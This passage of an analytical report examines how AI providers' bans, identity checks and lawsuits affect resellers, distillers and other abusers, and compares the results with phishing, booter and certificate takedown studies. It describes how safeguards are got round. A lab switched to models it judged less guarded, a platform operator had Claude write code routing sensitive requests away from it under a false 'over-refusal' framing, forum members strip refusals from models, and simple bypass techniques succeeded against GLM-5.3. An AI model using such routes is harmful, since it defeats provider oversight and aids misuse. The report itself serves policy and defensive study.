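So far, being identified and banned hasn't kept Moonshot or DeepSeek out for long. Anthropic named both companies in February and said it was strengthening its defences. It then counted 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, compared with 3.4 million in the February report, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, compared with 150,000. The totals can't be compared precisely because the February report doesn't give the length of the campaigns, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

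The Alibaba case suggests that a coordinated ban works only if it covers every pool, and the provider may discover the second pool only when traffic moves there. The provider could look for more accounts before acting, but the copying would continue in the meantime. Shared information could shorten the search. Team Cymru gave its list of relay addresses to the affected AI providers, which can look for accounts that connect from those addresses.

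"Organisation" can also mean either a real company or a type of customer account that anyone can register. The dating-app studio had what Anthropic calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations". Banning one of these is no more effective than banning an account. The useful step is to identify the real company or person behind them, which takes investigators.

Anthropic has also made stolen transcripts less useful for training by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Unlike bans, this applies to every account, including those nobody has detected. Restrictions on what the model answers can have a similar effect, and one of them led Zhipu to change its target, as the next section describes.

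### Identity checks on suspicion

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, and a wrongly suspected customer who has the right documents can keep the account. A provider can also require the check on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

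Pool operators now need a face and a document for each account, as well as an email address. Qian expects the trade to adapt by faking documents or paying real people to complete the check. The closest available price comes from a different scheme, the Worldcoin identity project, where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. At $30 each, identities for a pool of 5,000 accounts would cost $150,000, or about a tenth of a cent for each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. That cost alone would not deter a large company, but a small shop with 900 customers might well give up.

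The delay that identity checks cause could matter more than the cost they add. If recruiting 5,000 people takes months, the checks lengthen the return time, and judging by the models, that is as valuable as shortening the time to cut-off. But an operator can prepare identities in advance, just as it can prepare accounts. None of the sources measures how long an operator takes to replace a verified account, and Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of users it has checked or the share who failed.

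The checks also show only who opened the account, so the provider still does not know who the reseller's customers are. A stolen key is a different problem because its owner is a real customer who would pass the check. Passing may even reassure the provider about an account that a thief is using.

Okta recommends that providers require new customers to create a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, and reports that it has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys while easier routes are open, and Okta sells such login systems. Anthropic has instead tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it calls the most commonly exploited routes. If the discounts and credits offered there attract resellers, stricter checks should reduce the number of fake accounts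 and the profit on each.

### Legal action against resellers

A lawsuit can target the people behind a pool, who would otherwise keep opening accounts. LinkedIn sued two software companies and their chief executives in October 2025, alleging that they used millions of accounts to collect data from its site. Cimpanu reported in September 2026 that a California court had ordered the companies to stop. The order applies to the companies whichever accounts they use, but LinkedIn waited about eleven months for it.

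LinkedIn knew whom to sue, but the operators of resale services are often hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues studied 17 services and found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. Only one service had a valid company registration in China. Many operators are also outside the reach of American courts. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe about six people selling access to Claude and ChatGPT from an office building in Beijing. They argue that Washington nonetheless has the tools to pursue such resellers.

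China also has some reason to act against relay services. Qian says unregistered AI services are illegal there, though small ones usually escape punishment and large ones run a greater risk. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays. But the ministry was worried about leaked data, and Qian thinks Beijing has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

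Pressure on the companies that relays depend on could work faster than a lawsuit. Okta told Cloudflare that a reseller was using its service, which helps websites handle traffic and hides their servers' location. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main site but, as of 16 July 2026, had declined to act against a second address. Hosting companies are difficult to pressure because relays are spread across so many of them. Team Cymru found relays on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. Payments offer another route. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, but they would not help with the other 60% of relays.

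### Whether low prices mean weak enforcement

If providers banned accounts quickly, resellers would have to replace them more often and charge more. Resale prices could then show outsiders how well enforcement works, even if providers published nothing. Current prices look bad for the providers:

| Source | What was priced | Price as a share of the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Lenhard | The ten cheapest of 49 relays, June 2026 | 2.2% to 5.9% |
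| Okta | One reseller of Claude, July 2026 | 5% to 15% |
| Qian | Usual price of Claude in China, May 2026 | 10% to 30% |
| Cohen and Fogel | silver.inc, January 2026 | 40% to 60% |

The lowest price comes from Lenhard, whose widely quoted discount of 97.8% is the median at the cheapest relay he tracked and is weak evidence of the typical relay's discount. In one of his examples, $3,333 of Claude credit sells for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays about two cents per dollar of usage, which fits the other discounts. Lenhard mistakenly converts the example to $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make the relay almost eight times as expensive as Anthropic.

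To see when bans affect such prices, consider an operator who pays honestly for accounts. To avoid a loss, the operator must charge at least

lowest share of the official price = cost of the account / official value of what it delivers before the ban

Some resellers divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because it allows much more use than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose a full month's use would cost $4,000 at API prices and customers use it evenly. If the account lasts the month, the reseller can break even by charging 5% of the official price. If the provider bans it after three days, customers have received only $400 of use, and the break-even price rises to 50%. If the ban comes after a day and a half, the reseller can't offer any discount without losing money. For shared subscriptions like this, a price of 5% would be good evidence that accounts last for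 weeks.

An operator who opens accounts with stolen cards, or cancels the card payment afterwards, has almost no cost to recover and can sell access cheaply even if each account lasts an hour. Against such operators, fast bans would reduce the amount of access on sale more than they raised its price. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from accounts opened with stolen cards.

Subsidies, such as free credit from the provider, have the same effect. Several Chinese developers also say that relays sell access at a loss to attract customers, then profit by selling the recorded conversations as training data. Nobody has verified how common this is. If it is common, a rise in the value of that data could push prices down even while bans were getting faster.

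Cheaper relays may also be more likely to substitute a different model for the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 model offerings from three relays, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the relays. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays by price. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the link is plausible but unproven.

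Wu and colleagues' results were also unstable. When they retested 35 relay-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, seven had switched between passing and failing. They had excluded relays that lacked an English interface or took only cryptocurrency, which probably left out much of the Chinese trade. Still, three of the ten cheap relays showed no detectable difference, which suggests that some discounted access is genuine.

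Substitution can't easily explain the deepest discounts unless it is almost total. If a relay sends half its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, its costs fall only to 55% of the official price. To break even at 5% of the official price without cheap accounts, it would have to send nearly all its requests to a model that costs at most a twentieth as much. Some open-weight models may be cheap enough for that, but a customer paying for a top model would probably notice on difficult work.

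The advertised price can also be misleading. Relays charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For identical requests, five of the relays in the study by Wu and colleagues reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. On a request of 1,000 tokens, an extra 4,200 multiplies the input charge by 5.2, so even with an 80% discount the customer would pay slightly more than the official price for input.

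So a low price at one moment doesn't prove that bans are slow. A price change after a known enforcement action would be more informative, but none of these studies followed prices over time. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's introduction of identity checks in April. Qian still found discounts of 70% to 90% in May, and Lenhard found even larger ones in June, so the checks did not end cheap resale within about two months, though they may have raised prices from an even lower level.

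Demand can also move prices. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American companies release new models, though it could not confirm the cause. A price rise in those days might not be caused by bans. To separate the effects of bans and demand, researchers would need to buy from the same relays every week, test which model answers, count the tokens themselves, and compare the true price with the dates of bans and new releases.

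## Evidence on switching to other providers and local models

A person who loses access to Claude can turn to ChatGPT, Gemini or an open-weight model, so a ban may only move the misuse elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement. The earlier formula for an abuser's share of time with access omits this, because it counts anyone without an account as having no access to AI. A cut-off reduces an abuser's capability by the gap between the model they lost and the best one they can still use, for as long as that gap lasts.

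### Measuring what the abuser loses

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, offer a way to measure the gap. They compare a strong model that has safeguards with a weak one that will answer anything. A model's misuse rate, r, is the share of harmful tasks in a set T that it completes correctly for an attacker. The strong model's uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

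where r_attack is the strong model's misuse rate when the attacker tries to get past its safeguards, and r_weak is the weak model's rate when the attacker simply asks. An attacker who loses the strong model and falls back on the weak one loses Δ(T). If they can still use another company's hosted model, that model's rate replaces r_weak whenever it is higher.

The gap closes when the abuser regains access, or when a model that nobody can revoke becomes good enough for the task. If the gap stays constant until then,

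loss imposed = Δ(T) × the shorter of the return time and the catch-up time

An abuser who regains access three days after a ban loses only three days of uplift, no matter how far the hosted model is ahead of open-weight models. Even a permanent ban would help only until open-weight models caught up.

The result depends heavily on the choice of weak model. Brown and colleagues generated difficult biology questions and kept 50 that their weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Under attack, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered up to 51% of them correctly, an uplift of very roughly 30 percentage points. But the researchers also required three stronger models to agree on each answer, which they then counted as correct. Two of those three, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight. An abuser with DeepSeek-V3 would therefore have scored close to 100% and gained no uplift from GPT-5.

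One of the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B, is small enough to run on a gaming computer, while DeepSeek-V3 needs a large server. An abuser who is cut off can fall back only on the best model they can run or rent, which may be much weaker than the best one available for download.

### Where abusers have gone

The clearest case of switching involves Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model was the real replacement for Fable, since they used Opus mainly to grade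 that model's answers.

Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but the copying continued elsewhere. GLM-5.3 later proved very good at hacking. It is uncertain whether the copying contributed to this. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. If the copying did contribute, the switch also improved an open-weight model that other abusers can fall back on.

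The operator of the biology platform returned within days of a ban. Even before the ban, the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so switching took practically no time for those requests. After the ban, the operator added more permissive models and a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude by mistake. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

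Another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, stayed with Anthropic but used its weaker models, because its classifiers blocked such work on the better ones. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, with Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. This is probably the best published example of a safeguard imposing a real loss, though Anthropic could not have seen what, if anything, the researcher asked other companies' models.

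Some operations use several models from the start. The Chinese studio behind the dating apps had Claude play the invented characters, while a small model from another company suggested replies for its human workers and a third model edited profile pictures. OpenAI noticed a Chinese influence operator doing the same, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that abusers may use different models at different points in their work. An operator like this already has other accounts and working software, so it can replace one model with little work.

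Most of these people switched because a model refused or a classifier blocked them. A ban might have a different effect because it cuts off all use of the model, including for the harmless work that makes up much of a project, rather than just one kind of request. No published study seems to have followed a group of banned users to see how many switched, returned or gave up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

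Three organisations track how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, measured in months since a hosted model reached the same level. They are Epoch AI, a research organisation, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The figures below come from Epoch AI, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's most recent measurement.

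| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | The best since January, on average | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
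| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025, so by its own tests the lag has shrunk. Barry's later figure does not show that it has grown again, because Epoch AI uses a different index.

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. The model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

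Measuring how many months open-weight models lag behind hosted ones can also hide an important threshold. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is an exploit, or working attack, that lets the attacker run any program. The best hosted models achieved this for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none, so Kimi K3 could not replace them for someone who needed a complete browser exploit that month. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

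By September, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models as close. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the security firm Irregular also found the model capable in independent tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

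These comparisons probably overstate what an abuser loses. CAISI and AISI wanted to measure each American model's full ability, so they tested versions with some safeguards switched off. Abusers get the public version, which may refuse. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, but the same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. For a task that Claude reliably blocks, r_attack is close to zero and GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool, so an abuser banned from Claude loses nothing on that task.

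None of these assessments estimates a lag for biology, and AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were right. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, against 91% to 96% for three leading American models. On harder science problems, it scored about 75%, against 79% to 83%. Those scores suggest a small gap in textbook knowledge, but they don't measure how well a model helps someone plan and troubleshoot laboratory work.

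### What it takes to run a local model

The best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. eWeek gives the size of GLM-5.3 as about 700 billion parameters. In the compressed form that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, which is the same size, each parameter takes one byte, so the model fills 700 gigabytes before it has read a single prompt. A large gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, holds 141, so the model needs at least five of them and in practice probably a server with eight. Kimi K3 is four times as large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

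Renting is more realistic than buying. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $580 a day. The novice in the safety case, who has just under $30,000, could rent one for about seven weeks. A criminal group that steals millions could easily afford this, but a teenager who wants to write phishing emails would not pay that much.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best hosted models within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can run models about a year behind the best hosted ones, and someone who can rent a server can run models about half a year behind.

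Many people who use open-weight models pay a company to run them, often at a low price. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resemble. A hosting company can ban a customer, but it can't stop the customer from moving to another company that offers the same model.

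Evidence that criminals are switching to other providers and local models comes mainly from what they write to each other. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight, from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, especially among skilled members, who run them on rented servers. Members rank the models by how readily they comply, and some alter a model to remove its refusals. Altering a model takes technical skill, but only one person has to do it, because others can copy the result.

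Forum posts show interest, but some people who discuss a model never use it. There is at least one confirmed deployment, the Malian surveillance system. Claude did the difficult, one-time work of writing its software, and local models do the routine work every day.

### The case that bans achieve little

Most misuse doesn't need a very good model. Models that are now years old could write scam messages, fake news articles and phishing emails, and anyone can download a better model today. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing tests of harmful requests. For these tasks Δ(T) is about zero, so an abuser loses almost nothing from a ban, whether it comes after an hour or a month.

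Switching is also becoming possible for harder tasks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. An attacker can therefore exploit the few days before an update reaches users without an account that an American company could ban.

Bans may also leave defenders with less information. When abusers move to their own servers, no provider checks their requests, keeps records or warns their victims. Anthropic learned about the bird flu research only because the researcher was using Claude. If a ban barely reduces what an abuser can do but ends all monitoring, it could leave the public slightly worse off.

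### The case that the gap still matters

People go to great trouble to reach hosted models. Zhipu makes one of the best open-weight models and still wanted access to Fable. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping among other things to reach a Claude model before its release. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed. On the forums that Bitsight studied, jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Few people would bother with jailbreaks if a model without safeguards worked as well.

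The theft of API keys is weaker evidence for the same conclusion than it seems, because a thief may want a key mainly for the free computing or the cover it provides. Pogorelec describes the hacking tool MONST3R-AI, whose buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys and set a spending limit. Its seller runs no model, so the stolen keys supply all the computing power. Buyers might be just as happy with stolen access to a good open-weight model. A reseller on the same forums offers GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price, so there is a market for cheap access even to models anyone can download.

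The attempts to reach Fable and the unreleased Claude model are better evidence, because these actors wanted the best models even though cheaper ones were available. But they were unusual. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one copying case, so the other abusers in its report, including the key thieves, made do with weaker Claude models.

Providers' reports also give a one-sided view of demand, because they cover people who wanted hosted models enough to risk being caught but not those who were content with a local model.

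### Which harms a ban can still reduce

The sceptics are mostly right that bans do little to stop scams, propaganda and other bulk writing, because the operator can switch to another provider or a local model. Reconnecting their software takes some time, and the output may be slightly worse. A ban could still stop casual abusers who don't know how to set up an alternative, but nobody has measured how many of them there are.

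In LLMjacking, revoking a stolen key quickly is worthwhile whatever the thief does next, because the owner's bill stops growing as soon as the key stops working. A thief who switches to a local model also has to pay for the computing.

For break-ins, how much an attacker loses by switching to Kimi K3 depends on how many attempts they get. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten tries, while the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven. An attacker who can retry without consequences loses only some time and money. If the first failure alerts the victim, switching cuts the chance of success from 60% or 70% to 10%. The simulation had no defenders, so the real chances are probably lower for every model.

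The gap matters most for work that only the best models can do, such as finding new flaws in well-protected software. An effective ban can delay an attacker doing this work by about half a year, but the delay prevents harm only if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 was released.

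Advanced biology may belong in the same group, since the bird flu researcher apparently got much less help from weaker models. But without a good measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models in laboratory work, nobody can say how long a ban would protect the public.

### When providers share what they know

If one provider bans an abuser and the others don't know, the abuser can move to a hosted model that is nearly as good. If all of them act, the best remaining choice is an open-weight model. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best hosted and open-weight models at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the nearest rival is one point behind the provider that imposes the ban, the abuser loses one point when that provider acts alone and eight when every leading provider does. Sharing information can therefore make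 a ban much more effective, but the abuser can't lose more than the open-weight gap, and sharing doesn't help for tasks that open-weight models already do well.

Providers share some findings with each other. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details to the companies whose models the operation used for other roles and worked with them to disrupt the whole operation. In May, it also told other AI companies about the biology platform, but the operator was later sending requests to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't identify those models, so it is unclear whether their providers had received the warning, or whether the models were open-weight and not controlled by any provider.

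The warning also has to arrive quickly, because an operator with a fallback already connected switches in seconds. If the warning takes a week, the operator has the second provider's model for that week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how long its warnings take to reach other companies or how often they lead to a ban. Descriptions of an operation's habits should stay useful for longer than names and email addresses, which are easy to replace.

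Sharing information about abusive accounts would work better if it included companies that host open-weight models and companies that rent out servers. They could close an account after a tip, even though a server company normally can't see what its customer asks the model. But there are many of these companies, and an abuser needs only one that doesn't act.

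## Studies of takedowns and bans outside AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI misuse before and after a wave of bans. Researchers have made such comparisons for cyberattacks for hire and spam accounts, and have measured how long it takes to remove fake bank websites and revoke abused software certificates. The numbers from these studies don't carry over directly to AI accounts, but the studies show what happens after a removal.

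### What faster removal saves

A phishing site imitates a bank or shop to trick visitors into typing in their passwords. Banks ask the company that hosts the site to take it down. Moore and Clayton, in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, measured how long this takes. For eight weeks in early 2007, they checked each site reported to PhishTank, a public list, twice an hour until it disappeared. The 1,707 ordinary phishing sites lasted 58 hours on average after the report, though half were gone within 20 hours.

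Moore and Clayton also estimated the cost of delay, using visitor statistics that some of the hacked web servers had left open to the public. They expected about 25 victims at a site removed within a day and ten more for each further day. Cutting the removal time from a week to a day would spare 60 of 85 victims, and cutting it from two days to one would spare ten of 35. The estimate is rough because only 20 sites had usable daily figures. But victims kept arriving as long as a site was up, so even a slow removal did some good. Threatpost reports that criminals were still sending spam to advertise about 60% of the phishing sites that survived for a month.

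A stolen AI key is similar to a phishing site when the thief resells access, because the owner's bill grows every hour. The comparison fails when the harm comes from a single dangerous answer, because a model delivers that answer at once, while a phishing site does harm only as victims visit it.

Some intruders wait before causing obvious harm. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined login records for 159 hijacked Microsoft Office 365 accounts at 111 organisations. Intruders were active for at least a day in 51% of the accounts and for at least a week in 37%. Eleven accounts sent emails that security software flagged as phishing. The first such email came more than three days after the intruder's first detected login in seven of these accounts, and less than a day after it in the other four. Removing every intruder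 within three days of that login would have prevented the phishing from the seven accounts.

With only 11 accounts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 85%. The sample also includes only accounts that the security company Barracuda had already caught. In a small check, the researchers' rules missed 22% of the intruders' sessions, so some intruders may have arrived earlier than it appears in the records. The quiet days weren't necessarily harmless, since an intruder can read confidential email from the first login.

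Thieves of AI keys may also look around first, as the intruders in Entro's test did, but probably for much less than three days.

### How soon the services came back

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters rent out such attacks for a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the most extensive police action against booters up to that time. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time.

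Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 came back under new addresses, after a median of 19 hours and an average of 66 hours. All 11 in the second round came back, after a median of 42 hours. If nothing else interrupted the first-round booters that returned, they were offline on average for only about 2% of the 142 days between the two seizures. The time to cut-off was so long that, in the earlier formula for an abuser's share of time with access, the return time hardly matters.

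The police action still hurt the booters that returned, whose new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Worldwide, denial-of-service attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first round, according to data from sources including decoy servers, a network security company's alerts and the booters' own published totals. The drop lasted about six weeks at most, and the second round had little effect on the number of attacks. The six weeks may mostly reflect how long customers took to find another booter, since the booters that returned usually did so within days.

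The study can't isolate the effect of the seizures because police also arrested several suspected operators, set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and bought search advertisements saying that such attacks are illegal. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, so they were not entirely independent.

A reseller would probably not lose customers in the same way if an AI provider banned its accounts. The police seized the addresses that customers visited, whereas an AI provider bans the accounts behind a reseller's site and leaves the site online, so customers don't have to find a new one. Okta's complaint to Cloudflare about a reseller's site is more like the seizures.

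A cheaper measure, search advertising, worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran advertisements warning people who searched for booters that they could face prosecution. Vu and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation, which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The other countries serve as a comparison group, which the seizures lacked. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Similar warnings might deter a casual buyer of resold AI access who doesn't realise that the accounts are stolen, but they seem unlikely to deter an organised abuser.

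Operators who prepare in advance can return sooner. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter addresses. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one booter that was back among the million most popular websites three days later. Its new address had been registered about six months before the seizure and left unused, much as a reseller might keep a spare account.

The "rock-phish" gang was the best prepared of the operators in these studies and accounted for about half of the reports that Moore and Clayton collected. The gang ran its phishing sites through a pool of hacked computers. When a hosting company removed one, the sites switched to another, and the gang added new computers about as fast as it lost them. All its sites failed together only once in eight weeks. In a later version of the system, a hacked computer lasted a median of 20 hours, but the web addresses that relied on the pool lasted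 a median of 202 hours.

Moore and Clayton's study of takedowns against a gang is probably the closest measurement of what happens when a provider bans the accounts in a pool one at a time. Hosting companies could remove the gang's computers, and domain registrars, which sell web addresses, could cancel its addresses. The study found almost no connection between the days on which the two acted, which suggests that they rarely coordinated. An AI provider doesn't have this problem with accounts on its own service, because it controls all of them.

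### Disabling a merchant's stock

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tested a mass ban of this kind with Twitter's help. Over ten months they bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants at a median price of 4 cents each, for a total of just over $5,000 (MIT Technology Review, 2013). They identified patterns in how each merchant registered accounts, then searched a year of Twitter sign-ups for the same patterns and found several million more accounts. Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of all the accounts the merchants had registered, including those not yet sold.

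The researchers immediately placed new orders with the ten merchants they believed had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later, they bought another 6,879, and 54% were suspended. The ban had removed most of the stock, but the merchants could still register new accounts, and Twitter had not yet added the researchers' patterns to its sign-up checks.

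The ban raised the cost of a working account even though the merchants barely changed their prices. A buyer who paid 4 cents per account and received ten accounts, nine of them useless, had paid 40 cents for one that worked. Two weeks later, a working account would have cost about 9 cents. Bans could likewise raise the cost of resold AI access by making more of the accounts useless, even if the advertised price stayed the same.

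Disabling accounts before they are sold could prevent even a single dangerous request, because the buyer has not yet had a chance to send one. But the provider must find the accounts while the merchants still hold them. The Twitter accounts were a median of 31 days old when the researchers bought them, though some merchants registered accounts on demand and delivered them within a day. The method wouldn't work for stolen AI keys, since real customers opened those accounts.

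The study covers one mass ban on one service and followed the merchants for only two weeks after it. In the same study, sign-up checks seem to have had a more lasting effect on prices. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Merchants advertised phone-verified Facebook accounts for $0.45 to $1.50 each, compared with $0.10 for unverified ones. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't check whether these offers were genuine. These price differences support the case for identity checks on AI accounts, but they don't show how many abusers gave up because of the extra cost.

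The booter market also has suppliers, larger booters that receive customers' orders from some small booters through an API. After the first seizures, Vu and colleagues recorded the orders that software was still sending to the seized addresses, and ten booters accounted for 97% of these sessions. One customer, probably a reseller, was still sending hundreds of orders a day to a seized booter months later, apparently unaware of the seizure. A market that relies on a few suppliers should be easier to disrupt, but nobody has measured whether the trade in AI accounts is as concentrated.

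### Revoked certificates that computers still accepted

Software publishers sign their programs with a digital certificate so that Windows can verify who made them. The companies that issue these certificates, called certificate authorities, are supposed to check each applicant's identity and revoke any certificate used to sign malware. For *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim, Kwon and colleagues checked the authorities' revocation lists every day for about five months in 2017. Authorities revoked certificates an average of 171 days after antivirus companies first detected malware signed with them, with a median of 38 days.

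Industry rules gave certificate authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them. The researchers could see when antivirus companies detected the malware but not when anyone told the authority, so they couldn't determine how much of the delay was the authority's fault. The same problem would arise if outsiders timed an AI provider's response from the first public sign of abuse.

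Revoking a certificate can undo some past harm, unlike banning an AI account. The authority chooses the date from which the revocation applies, and Windows rejects files signed after that date, even if people have already downloaded them. Older malware remains valid if the date is too late, but the publisher's legitimate programs also stop being trusted if it is too early. An AI provider faces a similar choice when it disables a stolen key that the owner still needs.

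Certificate authorities often set the revocation date too late. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found this mistake in 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates (24%), which left 2,792 malicious files valid. They also found that 39% of the abused certificates still in force could probably no longer be revoked, in most cases because the certificate that the authority needed to sign its revocation notices had expired.

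AI providers should find it easier to enforce a revocation, because they run the servers that check the keys and don't depend on every Windows computer receiving the right information. A deleted Google key could keep working for 23 minutes, but that is a much smaller failure than a certificate that nobody can ever revoke.

Like AI providers, certificate authorities have trouble with customers who return under new names. After Sectigo, a certificate authority, revoked two certificates belonging to one malware distributor, the distributor used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which revoked only seven of them. The rules required authorities to refuse new certificates to known abusers, but an authority can do this only if it recognises them.

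### The slow cases behind an average

In all of these studies, a few slow cases pull the average well above the median:

| What the researchers timed | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of ordinary phishing sites | 20 hours | 58 hours |
| Removal of rock-phish web addresses, original system | 55 hours | 94 hours |
| Removal of rock-phish web addresses, later system | 202 hours | 454 hours |
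| Return of booters, December 2022 | 19 hours | 66 hours |
| Return of booters, May 2023 | 42 hours | 50 hours |
| Revocation of abused certificates | 38 days | 171 days |

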